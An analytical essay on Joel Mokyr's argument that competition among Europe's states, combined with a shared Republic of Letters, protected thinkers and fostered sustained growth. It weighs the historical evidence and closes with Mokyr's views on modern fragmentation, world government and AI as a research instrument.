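# Joel Mokyr on Europe's competing states, and what the argument implies for governing AI

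## What does Mokyr argue about Europe's competing states?

Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University who studies why some societies keep inventing and others stop. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half. The prize committee chose Mokyr because he had "identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (quoted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*). Mokyr argues that one prerequisite was political fragmentation, the division of Europe among many independent states, none able to rule the rest. He develops the argument at length in *A Culture of Growth* (2016).

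Mokyr wants to explain why sustained economic growth began in Europe. Economies had grown before, in Europe and in China, but the growth always levelled off. *The Enduring Riddle of the European Miracle* (Mokyr 2002) lists three constraints on this earlier growth. Higher incomes led to larger populations, which cancelled the gain. Wealth attracted tax collectors, monopolists and invading armies. And inventors mostly stumbled on techniques without knowing why they worked, so improving them was difficult and often impossible. The third constraint began to weaken in the eighteenth century, and after about 1800 growth did not level off. Mokyr cites the economist William Easterly's estimate that the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries rose from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to about 30 to 1 today.

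Mokyr credits a change in how Europeans treated knowledge. Between 1500 and 1700 they gradually stopped regarding Aristotle, Ptolemy and Galen as final authorities and began to build an understanding of nature that inventors could use. Many powerful Europeans wanted to stop this, as powerful people did elsewhere, and Mokyr uses the competition between Europe's states to explain why they failed.

### An old idea about small states

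Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, traces the argument to the eighteenth century. David Hume wrote in 1742 that small states favour learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". He meant intellectual authority as well as the power of kings. A great reputation can also smother free thought, and neighbouring countries that are jealous of one another are less ready to accept each other's great names. Immanuel Kant argued in 1784 that a state which restricts its citizens' liberty hurts its own trade and so loses power relative to its neighbours. Ambitious rulers therefore concede freedom out of self-interest. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline, wrote that the Roman Empire "filled the world", whereas the victim of a tyrant in the Europe of his own day could find refuge and a new career across a border.

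Eric Jones developed these remarks into economic history in *The European Miracle* (1981), which described Europe as a "states system", a set of rival states that competed with and copied one another. Rulers needed taxpayers and skilled subjects, much as firms need customers, so they had strong reason not to drive them away.

Mokyr accepts much of this but doubts the part about taxes. Britain, the most successful economy, was also among the most heavily taxed, and much of what European governments collected went on wars that fragmentation had caused. He thinks the larger benefit of fragmentation was to intellectual life. Spolaore (2019), in *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her*, a review essay on the book, observes that this takes the argument back to Hume, who cared more about freedom of thought than about taxation. Mokyr adds a more exact account of how the censors failed and of the scholarly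 community that made their failure productive.

### Why suppression failed

The story starts with the people who stand to lose from something new. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, treats their resistance as rational. Almost every new technique leaves somebody worse off, and those people have no reason to accept the market's verdict if some other way of deciding would favour them. He writes a society's decision on a new technique as a weighted mix of three procedures:

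G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G_M is the market outcome, G_D is the decision of some empowered group (a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, or even a mob or a dictator), and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β determine how much each procedure counts. The losers can therefore oppose the technique itself or try to change the weights, for instance by demanding a licensing agency, which would lower α.

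Ideas provoke the same reaction. A theology faculty whose standing rests on Aristotle has a lot to lose if he turns out to be wrong. In *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr calls the ability of such incumbents to suppress innovation and persecute dissenters "coercion bias". The software engineer Tim Bray quotes the passage in a review of the book.

In Europe, though, each incumbent could coerce people only within its own territory. The authorities could keep an idea out of circulation only if they all suppressed it, and to do that they first had to agree on which orthodoxy to defend. Mokyr calls their inability to do so a "coordination failure". The Catholic Church was the only body that might have organised the effort, and the Reformation had removed whole countries from its control. The conservatives also quarrelled with each other. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic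 power, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal who was leading the Catholic reaction in England.

Some arithmetic (not Mokyr's) helps show why coordination between rulers matters. Suppose a single emperor has a 90 percent chance of banning a book, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it can be printed legally. If the empire is divided among ten rulers who decide independently, each as likely to ban the book as the emperor was, the chance that at least one allows it is 65 percent. If the ten act together, the chance falls back to 10 percent. Mokyr's own point about the historical states is similar. Some were more tolerant than others, but his argument requires only that Europe's rulers were not all intolerant of the same things at the same time.

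A threatened thinker could then escape a hostile authority by moving to another jurisdiction. Sometimes only the manuscript had to cross the border. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his *Dialogo*, which defended the view that the earth moves round the sun. In a VoxEU column based on sections of *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr recounts that smugglers took Galileo's work out of Italy and Protestant cities printed it. The *Dialogo* was republished in Strasbourg in 1635. The *Discorsi*, his late work on mechanics, came out in 1638 in Leiden, where the Inquisition had no power over printers. Galileo himself stayed under house arrest near Florence.

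Christian Wolff taught philosophy at Halle, in Prussia, where his colleagues persuaded the king in 1723 that his views endangered the realm. The king gave him forty-eight hours to leave Prussia or hang. Wolff left in time and found a post in Marburg, and in 1740 the next king, Frederick the Great, invited him back.

Exit works only if somebody will take the fugitive in, and rival rulers often had reason to. A famous scholar brought prestige and could give advice, and sheltering a persecuted one might also embarrass an enemy. The Italian monk Tommaso Campanella spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan prison for activity against Spain, and after his release he was soon in trouble again. The French, glad to embarrass the Spanish, got him out of Italy through their ambassador, and the court of Louis XIII honoured him. His long imprisonment shows that exit did not protect everyone when they needed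 it.

Still, a ruler who persecuted a thinker now risked losing a gifted subject to a rival while the idea kept circulating. Trying to suppress an idea could even promote it. When the public hangman in Paris burned a book by Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, the publicity gave the book many more potential readers. Mokyr argues that by the eighteenth century most governments had understood this and seldom tried hard to suppress ideas.

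Mokyr looks for signs that governments were giving up on persecution in the biographies of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. If they were, fewer people would have needed to flee. People in the sample born between 1500 and 1550 moved 4.8 times on average, and those born between 1650 and 1700 moved 3.3 times. Half of the earlier group died outside the country or city-state of their birth, compared with just under a third of the later group. Both figures fell even though travel was getting easier. Mokyr acknowledges that the figures are suggestive at best. His sources rarely show whether people moved to flee persecution or to find a teacher or a salary, and movement could have fallen for other reasons.

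### Rulers bidding for talent

Rivalry between states helped intellectuals in two ways, according to Bateman's (2016) review of Mokyr's book, also titled *A Culture of Growth*. Those who met resistance could find refuge in another country, and courts across Europe competed to host and fund the greatest thinkers.

In *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, Mokyr (2017) describes an episode that shows the second effect almost in isolation. Vincenzo Viviani was a Florentine mathematician who had studied under Galileo in the last years of Galileo's life. By 1666 he was so well regarded that Louis XIV of France and King John II Casimir of Poland both offered him lucrative positions. Grand Duke Ferdinand de Medici made a counteroffer and appointed him court mathematician. Persecution played no part, and Viviani benefited from Europe's divisions without having to move, because the two foreign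 offers were enough to win him a better position at home.

Kings relied mostly on the opinions of other mathematicians to tell a good mathematician from a bad one. Mokyr calls this arrangement a market for ideas, in which innovators compete to persuade others and their peers reward them with reputation. Reputation then brings patronage, such as a university chair, a pension or a place at court. Patrons had practical motives as well as vanity. Many scholars had trained as physicians and treated their patrons, and Galileo, while teaching at Padua, did freelance work for the Venetian arsenal and invented a compass for aiming guns.

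Bray objects to the market language because markets have prices and ideas are free. This is a reasonable criticism of the metaphor, but it weakens Mokyr's argument less. The kings of France and Poland were bidding for Viviani's services and the prestige of employing him, while his theorems were available to anyone who could read them.

The option of moving to another state lowers the penalty a thinker can expect for a dangerous idea, while competition among rulers for talent raises the expected reward for a good one. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, rulers could compete to hire the same gunnery expert and still agree on which heretics to execute.

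### One audience across many states

Fragmentation on its own can also hurt a thinker by leaving him with a tiny audience. In the VoxEU column, Mokyr illustrates the problem with a 1769 letter in which the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that it was not worth his while to make the steam engine for "three counties only", but well worth it to make it "for all the world". The same reasoning applies to a treatise on astronomy. Writing one takes the same work whether ten people read it or ten thousand, so few would have bothered if every small state had been an intellectual world of its own.

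European scholars escaped this because they had an audience in other countries. They shared Latin, a classical education and a common Church heritage, and after 1500 the printing press and better postal services helped their work travel faster. They formed a network across the continent, which they called the Republic of Letters, and exchanged and judged one another's work by letter and in print. Some members, known as "intelligencers", copied letters and passed them along. When the English physician William Harvey argued that the blood circulates, universities all over Europe considered his claim, and though they condemned him at first, they eventually accepted his argument.

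The Republic of Letters also supplied rules for judging such disputes. Scholars came to expect observation, experiment and mathematics where earlier generations had appealed to ancient texts. They credited a discovery to whoever announced it first, so a scholar gained little by keeping his findings secret. Recognition mattered even to people who did not need money, such as Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a prosperous Dutch draper who studied microscopic life. He sent his findings to the Royal Society in London, and after his election as a Fellow in 1680 he had the honour engraved on his tombstone. These rules further weakened any one ruler's power over scholars, because a scholar's standing now depended on people in other countries, whom his own prince could not command.

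Mokyr therefore regards fragmentation as necessary but not sufficient for Europe's take-off, since India, the Middle East and Africa were also politically divided for long periods without a comparable one. He borrows from the French sociologist Jean Baechler the idea of a middle ground between a single empire, which has too little competition, and a world of isolated islands, which wastes most of what each inventor learns. The best case is a market for ideas "much larger than the unit of control".

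Mokyr's 2005 paper gives a Chinese example of exit without the larger audience. Chu Shun-shui, an independent-minded scholar, fled China after the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Annam, in what is now Vietnam, imprisoned him, and Japan twice refused him permission to stay before finally letting him in. There he became adviser to a great lord and attracted a considerable following, but his work remained unknown in China until a later generation of refugees came across it in Japan after 1898. Chu had no link to readers in China comparable to the Leiden printers, who could get Galileo's work back to scholars all over Europe within a few years.

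### Cardwell's law

Mokyr's interest in rival states goes back to an observation by Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology, that no society stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr named this pattern Cardwell's law and discussed it in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), his history of invention. One explanation is that incumbents resist change. Each success creates a group with something to protect, and eventually such groups gain enough political influence to block whatever would replace them.

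Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, tested the logic with a simulation. He modelled the struggle between innovators and their opponents as a random process in which institutions also adapt. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy drifts into permanent stagnation (an "absorbing barrier" in probability theory). When he modelled several competing economies, each still obeyed Cardwell's law, but the group as a whole did not. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, and Mokyr claims only that the result is consistent with history. But it puts the case for fragmentation in its most general form. Any one society will probably stop inventing at some point, but if there are many, and they are independent enough not to stop together, at least one will probably still be inventing, and the others can learn from it later.

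In *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr says that breaking out of Cardwell's law takes both pluralism and competition, along with a way to distribute knowledge so that people can challenge and correct it. The Republic of Letters distributed knowledge in this way.

Mokyr describes Europe's success as an "emergent property", a large result that nobody intended, produced by many smaller interactions. Louis XIV wanted famous men at his court, and Viviani presumably wanted a good income. Spolaore notes that in Mokyr's account even open science was a by-product of scholars trying to build reputations that would win them patronage. The rulers who sheltered each other's dissidents also fought ruinous wars, and many would have imposed one faith on the whole continent if they could. Mokyr writes that with fairly minor changes to the course of events, Europe might have ended up under "an obscurantist Catholic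 regime", and the Republic of Letters would have become a theocracy run by Jesuits.

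## How well does the historical evidence support the argument?

Only one region made the first transition to sustained growth, so economic historians cannot test Mokyr's argument by comparing several that did. They have instead studied politically divided regions that did not make the transition, considered what Europe might have been like under an empire, and used records of thousands of scholars to measure parts of his proposed mechanism.

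### Other divided regions

India, the Middle East and Africa were also politically divided, but Mokyr argues that Europe differed because it also had a single audience for ideas. In the VoxEU column, he traces this audience back to the Middle Ages, when Europe's few scholars already worked across borders. By 1500, the leading scholars paid little attention to national boundaries. Juan Luis Vives, for example, was a humanist born in Valencia who studied in Paris, lived mostly in Flanders, belonged to an Oxford college and tutored Henry VIII's daughter Mary.

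This reply changes the thesis, because Gibbon and Kant credited rivalry between states, while Mokyr credits rivalry combined with a shared intellectual culture. The revised thesis is better because it offers a reason why some divided regions stagnated. It is also harder to refute, since Mokyr derived it from the European case it is meant to explain.

A fair test would need another region that combined political fragmentation with a shared scholarly culture. The Islamic world around the year 1000 is a candidate. The caliphate had broken up into rival courts, scholars from Spain to Central Asia wrote in Arabic, and the physician and philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna) spent his career moving from one court to the next. Science flourished, but sustained economic growth did not follow. Mokyr could reasonably answer that these scholars had no printing press, but the more conditions he adds, the less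 fragmentation itself explains.

### Would an empire have prevented growth?

Walter Scheidel, a historian of Rome, gives fragmentation an even larger role than Mokyr does. In *Escape from Rome* (2019) he argues that nearly everything historians credit with causing modern growth, from parliaments to overseas trade, depended on Europe's division. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, reviews the book and finds its case "fairly persuasive", though he had already stressed fragmentation in his own research.

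Scheidel starts by noting that Rome and Han China were both large empires with professional bureaucracies and standing armies, and that both collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunified China in the sixth century, but nobody did the same for Europe. European rulers gradually lost the Roman tax system and had to bargain with their nobles for money and soldiers, while the Church and many towns held power of their own. Parliaments and self-governing cities grew out of the rulers' weakness.

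Scheidel tests whether Europe's division was a fluke by examining the occasions when someone might have rebuilt an empire, such as Justinian's reconquest of Italy, the Mongol invasions and the rise of the Habsburgs. He asks how much history would have to change for each attempt to succeed. He concludes that the chances were always low and fell over time, because by the early modern period other powers combined against any state that came close. This fits poorly with Mokyr's view that fairly minor changes could have left Europe under a repressive Catholic regime. If Scheidel is right, Europe's division was secure, and only the intellectual culture that grew up within it was fragile.

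Europe's division may also have accompanied growth without causing it. Koyama describes a simulation he built with three colleagues, in which Eurasia begins as a grid of small independent polities that fight one another, with terrain and farm productivity deciding who wins. China always ends up united, while Europe tends to stay divided. This suggests that Europe's division had geographical causes and did not result from its later prosperity, although the same geography might also have helped growth directly.

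Koyama cautions that historians can link fragmentation to many developments but cannot yet say "how much it mattered" to each. His other main reservation is that most of this research compares Europe with China, and much less of it covers the Middle East and India, which are the harder cases for the theory.

He also points out that the states' size matters. The Greek and Italian city-states were rich, and British income per head did not pass that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. But their wealth attracted larger neighbours, and they could not keep paying for their defence. In Koyama's reading, Europe's system of medium-sized states was new.

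### An inventive empire

Song China (960–1279) is the standard counterexample, an empire that was evidently very inventive. Its craftsmen developed gunpowder weapons and the navigational compass, and its printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg.

Koyama answers by calling such episodes "efflorescences", a term from the historian Jack Goldstone. Trade and cities expand and incomes rise, but the growth eventually stops. This is compatible with Mokyr's argument, since he wants to explain why growth continued after 1800 and accepts that it had begun many times before. But the label is a little too convenient, because anyone can apply it to an inventive empire once its growth has ended. The Mongols conquered the Song, and nobody knows how long Song growth would otherwise have lasted.

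The Song was also less unified than the counterexample requires. It shared the region with rival states throughout, and in 1127 it lost all of northern China to one of them. Koyama cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who observes that China was often divided and often at war before 1683. If rivalry helped make the Song inventive, that supports the case for fragmentation, but it also undermines the simple contrast between a divided Europe and a united China.

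The Ming dynasty ruled a more thoroughly unified China, and its voyages are better evidence of what a single authority can do. In the early fifteenth century the court sent out fleets at enormous expense, then stopped when its political preferences changed. No European ruler could have ended his rivals' voyages.

### What censorship cost Italy

Mokyr's argument assumes that suppression does serious damage when it works. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) estimate that damage. They identified 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues, then looked for the scholars' names in the Index, the Catholic Church's list of prohibited books, which Pope Paul IV first issued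 in 1559.

In 1470–1539, the median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications, compared with 53 in Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749, the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European one was 51. Censorship had mostly affected the best authors. In the earlier period, the median censored author had about thirteen times as many publications as the median scholar, but by the end only about six times as many. Blasutto and de la Croix think that talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, was a competent mathematician who left the field and became an authority on canon law.

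War, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic could also have caused the decline. To isolate the effect of censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the last, and printers choose between books that conform to Church doctrine and books that do not. They estimate that by censoring 18 percent of the non-conformist books, the Church cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52 percent to 29 percent over about two centuries. Without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher, which implies an even larger gap in the number of publications. About half the loss came from the move into safe subjects. The fall in Italian incomes had roughly a quarter of the effect of censorship. These figures depend on the model, since there was no uncensored Italy for comparison.

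The study measures the harm done by suppression, but does not test whether leaving for another state protected scholars. Its evidence is still relevant because Italy was itself divided into many states. The censored scholars came from all over the peninsula, and recent estimates suggest that the Church's bans had more force outside the Papal State than historians used to think. A border gives an author little protection when the authorities on both sides enforce the same bans. This supports Mokyr's emphasis on coordination, and it means the number of states is a poor measure of how much protection fragmentation gives.

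Outside Italy, the Church struggled to enforce its bans. Other governments kept their own lists of forbidden books but, except in Spain, generally enforced them less well. Median publications per scholar in Spain and Portugal fell from 47 to 6 between 1470–1539 and 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland the median rose from 77 to 137, though the earlier figure comes from only 57 scholars. So the collapse was regional, as Mokyr would predict, but these countries differed in many other ways.

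### Competition for professors

Competition for talent is easier to study, because universities left records of whom they employed. In *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*, the economists de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues collected data on 47,897 scholars at 198 European universities and other teaching institutions between 1000 and 1800. For 33,301 of these scholars, the economists estimated how the choice of university depended on its distance from the scholar's birthplace, its reputation and whether its city governed itself.

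Most scholars preferred to work near home. The better ones minded distance somewhat less, and a university's prestige attracted scholars at the top of the ability scale more than twice as strongly as it attracted obscure ones.

The team then simulated how much this sorting added to the output of Europe's universities. They put the gain at 54 percent before the Black Death and about 30 percent at the start of the Scientific Revolution, but only 10 to 15 percent after 1650. The calculation assumes that good scholars make each other more productive. Without that assumption the gain would be zero, because it would not matter who worked where.

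The gains from this market shrank as the Industrial Revolution approached, which makes it harder to link the two. One reason may be that leading scientists were moving to academies, which the study does not cover. As a rough check, the team looked at astronomers and mathematicians with Moon craters named after them. Almost 70 percent of those active before 1650 were university professors. Among those active afterwards, 42 percent were professors and 88 percent belonged to an academy.

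De la Croix and colleagues credit political fragmentation with keeping universities free of central control, but they do not test this, and they have no unified Europe for comparison. Some of their own examples suggest that competition did not need separate states. In 1583 the University of Valence sent a messenger to Grenoble, also in the kingdom of France, to recruit a famous lawyer, Jean-Antoine de Lescure. He asked for 1,500 pounds a year and settled for 1,200 and a house. A jealous colleague then threatened to leave and got a raise. In 1578 the astronomer Jeronimo Muñoz left Valencia for Salamanca, both ruled by the Spanish king. Competition for talent requires many independent employers, which a large kingdom can have, though a thinker fleeing the king still needs another country to go to.

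### Free cities

A third study, Serafinelli and Tabellini's *Creativity over time and space* (2022), mainly tests the effect of local freedom. It traced 21,906 notable artists, scholars, scientists and business people in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. It examined what happened when a city became a commune, meaning that it gained a participatory government with some independence from the Church, the king or a feudal lord.

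Serafinelli and Tabellini found that births of famous creative people were about 25 percent above the average in the century when a city became a commune. Their estimate rises to almost 50 percent when they use the spread of communes elsewhere in the region to help rule out purely local causes. The inflow of famous people from other cities also almost doubled. City size and wages did not predict creativity. The sample comes from an online database whose volunteer editors decided who counted as notable. The database records where people were born and died but not where they did their main work.

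Fragmentation contributed indirectly by helping cities win self-government. Cities in northern Italy did so by exploiting the conflict between the Emperor and the Pope, while communes were rare or absent in the kingdom of Naples and Sicily, where the ruler was strong. But a thinker in a free city benefited from its laws even if he never had to leave.

Serafinelli and Tabellini also find that the distance between birthplace and place of death changed little over the centuries. Mokyr tentatively interpreted a fall in the number of moves by scientists and other creative people as a sign that fewer needed to flee. Distance and number of moves are different measures, but the stable distances do not support his interpretation.

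None of the three studies isolates the effect of being able to flee persecution. A direct test might compare ideas that one government banned but a neighbour tolerated with similar ideas that every government within reach banned.

### From ideas to growth

Even if fragmentation protected thinkers, Mokyr still has to connect their work to factories and incomes. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, a survey of research on culture and the Industrial Revolution, Voth calls such theories "inherently hard to test". Only one country can industrialise first, cultural traits tend to come in bundles and change slowly, and European countries share so many of these traits that they provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests. Voth also cites archival work on the English Midlands, where the partnership of Watt and Boulton was highly unusual and most local businessmen who took an interest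 in science seem to have treated it as entertainment.

Mokyr concedes part of this. He writes in the VoxEU column that the role of knowledge in the Industrial Revolution is "still controversial, and rightly so", and that few eighteenth-century inventions came purely from science. But he argues that artisans would eventually have run out of improvements without a better understanding of nature. He gives the example of the marine chronometer, which the watchmaker John Harrison perfected two centuries after the mathematician Gemma Frisius suggested the idea. Voth also reports some statistical support. French towns with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work, adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. This is evidence for the influence of ideas, but the towns were all in one state, so it cannot show whether fragmentation mattered.

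Voth thinks researchers can speak more confidently about structural conditions such as fragmentation than about the origins of individual genius. *A Culture of Growth* relies on both. It devotes a chapter each to Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton as "cultural entrepreneurs", people who deliberately changed what others believed. Relying so heavily on two men leaves open why such people appeared and found followers in seventeenth-century England and not, say, in Song China, which also had printing. Bacon and Newton both lived through the upheavals that followed the English Reformation, which may have made people readier to listen. Mokyr's best defence is that his argument about fragmentation does not need either man in particular. In the column he emphasises institutions "at the level of the continent", above all the Republic of Letters, which would have given any talented newcomer an audience.

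Voth also notes that religious division let free thinkers escape, but persecution arguably grew after the Reformation as the Catholic Church fought to recover lost ground. Blasutto and de la Croix describe how Pope Clement VII liked Copernicus's theory when he learned of it in 1533, but the Church condemned it as heresy in 1616. Religious division may therefore have caused some of the persecution that free thinkers were escaping.

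### Clans and corporations

Mokyr's more recent work gives less weight to fragmentation. *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), which he wrote with the economists Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, compares how people in Europe and China organised cooperation. People in China relied heavily on clans, whose members claimed a common ancestor, while unrelated people in Europe formed what the book calls corporations, such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing cities. To cooperate, strangers needed explicit rules and ways of making joint decisions, and these practices later shaped European law and representative government.

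This could have affected technology through apprenticeship. Voth summarises a 2018 study, co-written by Mokyr, arguing that Chinese clans largely limited masters and apprentices to working with relatives. European apprentices could train outside the family, so good techniques spread further and masters had more to gain from a reputation for skill.

In this account, fragmentation is still an early difference between the two regions, which clans and corporations then amplified. Weak and divided rulers left room for corporations to form, and the corporations caused much of what followed. The revised account may answer the objection about India and the Middle East better than market size does, because a region could have many rival rulers and still have few self-governing bodies of unrelated people. But it makes the separate effect of fragmentation even harder to measure.

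### Contributing, necessary or sufficient?

Fragmentation was not enough on its own, as Mokyr accepts. It may have been necessary for the first take-off, but the case for that depends on counterfactual reasoning about one continent, and Song China shows that an empire could get at least part of the way. Not every later country needed fragmentation, since China eventually reached sustained growth as a unified state, using many techniques that had originated elsewhere.

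The evidence best supports the weaker claim that fragmentation contributed to Europe's growth. Censorship appears to have greatly harmed Italian scholarship, but the harm did not spread to the whole continent. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth fragmentation explains. The evidence is thinnest for exit, the part of the mechanism that most clearly requires separate states. That evidence still consists mainly of individual cases, such as those of Galileo's books and Christian Wolff.

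## What has Mokyr said about fragmentation today and about AI?

Mokyr has applied his argument to the present despite the thin evidence on exit. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, given on 8 December 2025, he said that technological progress can continue, though bad institutions could still stop it. He listed political fragmentation among several "sources of concern", even though he credits it with Europe's rise.

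In his slides, Mokyr describes the world as "still politically fragmented and competitive and becoming more so". His modern example of how competition between nations has been good for science is the "Sputnik effect". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States responded by greatly expanding research. But Mokyr called fragmentation a "knife-edge problem", because it can also lead to disasters such as the outbreak of the First World War in August 1914. By his count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 without a conflict that killed more than 1,000 people a year.

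Europe was therefore at war in about seven years out of every eight, including most of the period in which Europeans transformed science. Ordinary wars were terrible but did not stop progress. The disasters that worry Mokyr are rarer and much larger. In *The Next Age of Invention*, a 2014 essay for the magazine *City Journal*, he noted that five years after Sputnik the superpowers came "frighteningly close to a nuclear confrontation". We cannot learn from early modern history whether the benefits of rivalry outweigh this kind of risk, because none of Europe's rival princes could have destroyed the whole continent.

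### A world under one government

Mokyr had used the knife-edge image more than thirty years earlier, in *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay for the magazine *Reason*. Yugoslavia was breaking up while Western Europe was integrating, and Mokyr asked whether economists should want more integration. He favoured free trade and the free exchange of ideas but was wary of merging policies, institutions and laws. The essay also contains his most direct statement about world government. He expected economic progress to end sooner or later under one, "no matter how benevolent and enlightened".

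His reason was Cardwell's law. He compared history to a relay race in which each society carries the torch for a while before handing it on. If every society lived under one set of laws, no other society would be left to take the torch. Mokyr thought the Roman Empire was the closest the world had come to this, and that only people outside the empire rescued it from complete stagnation.

Mokyr preferred a world of a few large, open blocs that competed with one another, such as Europe, North America and the Pacific, and did not conclude that more division is always better. The blocs would have to stay separate, avoid breaking up from within and keep their rivalry peaceful. He warned that European integration might have long-term drawbacks, but thought it could still be a net improvement if competition between the blocs replaced competition inside Europe.

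Mokyr wrote in the essay that the United States was gradually conceding many industries to other nations, and that many people felt it was about to succumb to Cardwell's law. The United States went on to lead the world in the internet and AI. This does not refute the law, which sets no deadline, but the lack of a deadline makes the law a poor guide to how soon a world government would stagnate.

In the *City Journal* essay, Mokyr applied the argument to regulation. He complained that regulators, lawsuits and campaigners were holding back new medicines and other technologies. He wrote that this might seriously impede progress if the United States were the entire world. Because there are other countries, he expected the argument that "if we don't do this, someone else will" to win. If Europeans kept resisting genetically modified crops, for instance, some other nation would develop them and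 profit. He conceded that people had good reasons to feel uneasy about creating new species, but thought somebody would take the risk anyway. Competition between states therefore weakens a ban whether or not the ban is wise. Mokyr counted this as an advantage because he thought excessive caution was the bigger problem.

He reasoned the same way about American cuts to science funding in *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), an interview with the research organisation Aventine. He expected the cuts to push the cutting edge of innovation to other countries, mainly China. Overall progress might slow during the move, he said, but innovation would continue as long as the world is "not a single entity" whose science budget one fool can slash.

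### Open borders in a divided world

In the Nobel lecture, Mokyr listed four conditions that matter most for producing new knowledge. Talented people need rewards for innovating, and nobody should threaten them for challenging accepted views. The market for ideas has to be open and decentralised, with no participant powerful enough to dominate it. Creative people must be free to move wherever they can do their best work. And governments should be "goldilocks", neither too controlling nor too absent.

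Fragmentation is not one of the four, and a single large country could meet most of them, since tenure, prizes and patents do not require more than one state. Mokyr described the American research system as decentralised and highly competitive, with many universities, hospitals and firms bidding for the same people. Other jurisdictions matter most for freedom of movement, because a scientist in trouble with a national government cannot escape it by changing universities. They also provide some protection against a government that becomes too controlling.

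That insurance does little good if people cannot cross the borders. Mokyr therefore regards economic nationalism and hostility to immigrants as threats to progress, even in a world with many competing states. He warned in the lecture that sanctions, tariffs and support for "strategic industries" could seriously slow progress. On immigration, he said that scientists and engineers will go elsewhere if a country becomes less hospitable. In a 2024 interview with the Swiss newspaper *NZZ* (Fuster and Bachmann, *It is geniuses who move a country forward, not the average citizen*), he gave the example of Germany's leading scientists, many of whom moved to the United States after Hitler came to power. He called this a stroke of luck for American research.

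The example works because the United States let them in. A country that closes its borders mostly harms itself while others stay open, but if all the leading countries closed theirs, a persecuted scientist would have nowhere to go. Europe's censors failed partly because they could not coordinate, but governments can all shut out foreigners without coordinating, since each can do it for domestic reasons.

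Mokyr repeated the four conditions in a speech at CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, in March 2026. The school's summary, *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, lists economic nationalism, populism, xenophobia and misinformation as the forces working against them. It doesn't mention fragmentation, but the school may have left that out.

His remarks on the decades before 1914 show how hard it is to stay on the knife edge. In the *Reason* essay he wrote that national rivalry after 1870 was a powerful stimulus to inventors, especially in Germany. Fritz Haber, who invented a process for fixing nitrogen from the air, was an ardent nationalist. Speaking to Fuster and Bachmann, Mokyr said that the nationalism of the same period led to the First World War, and he called deglobalisation "madness". The two accounts are compatible, but together they imply that a government at the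 time could not easily have told whether the rivalry was still healthy.

China raises a similar difficulty. Mokyr visited Beijing soon after the Nobel announcement and said he would like China to go as fast and as far as it can (Wang, 2025, *Nobel Laureate Mokyr on AI, Innovation and the Uneasy Marriage of Tech and State*, a *Caixin* cover story). According to Caixin's AI-generated summary of the interview, he linked Europe's past fragmentation to today's global competition, which he thinks benefits everyone as long as it stays peaceful. Yet in the Nobel lecture he named Xi Jinping among the autocrats who are hostile to free research. If China takes the lead anyway, his four conditions may matter less than he thinks.

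Mokyr does not think innovation requires democracy. In an interview with Guy Rolnik of the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, *I'm Not Sure Democracy Will Survive* (2025), he said he could imagine democracy disappearing while technology kept advancing. He pointed out that the societies that produced Newton, Galileo and Spinoza were not democratic. But thinkers in seventeenth-century Europe could often publish or move abroad, so the comparison applies to China only if its scientists can do the same.

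### AI as a research instrument

Mokyr sees AI mainly as a tool for doing science. His theory of growth relies on a feedback loop in which science improves technology, and better technology helps scientists discover more. In the lecture he traced one such loop. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere has pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. X-ray crystallography, a technique for working out the structure of molecules, later contributed to more than twenty Nobel prizes.

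He expects AI to continue this pattern and called it "a fabulous RA", or research assistant. He showed a paragraph that ChatGPT had written in less than twenty seconds, praising AI as a research assistant. His examples included GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. Two days earlier, in an interview with the Nobel Prize organisation (2025), he had compared AI to the telescope with which Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons.

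The comparison explains how AI can speed up science, but it is less useful for thinking about AI's dangers. A telescope needs an astronomer to use it, whereas companies are building AI systems to carry out long tasks on their own.

Mokyr told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things, and that asking him was like asking Thomas Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. He does not expect AI to bring abundance, and would be happy if it merely kept living standards from falling as the climate changes, populations age and governments accumulate debt. He is not worried about mass unemployment, because he expects ageing societies to run short of workers.

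He is less careful about the worst outcomes. In October 2025 he told the American radio programme Marketplace that he did not think "any of the pessimistic predictions about AI" would come true (*Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*). This is hard to reconcile with his own account of how technologies go wrong.

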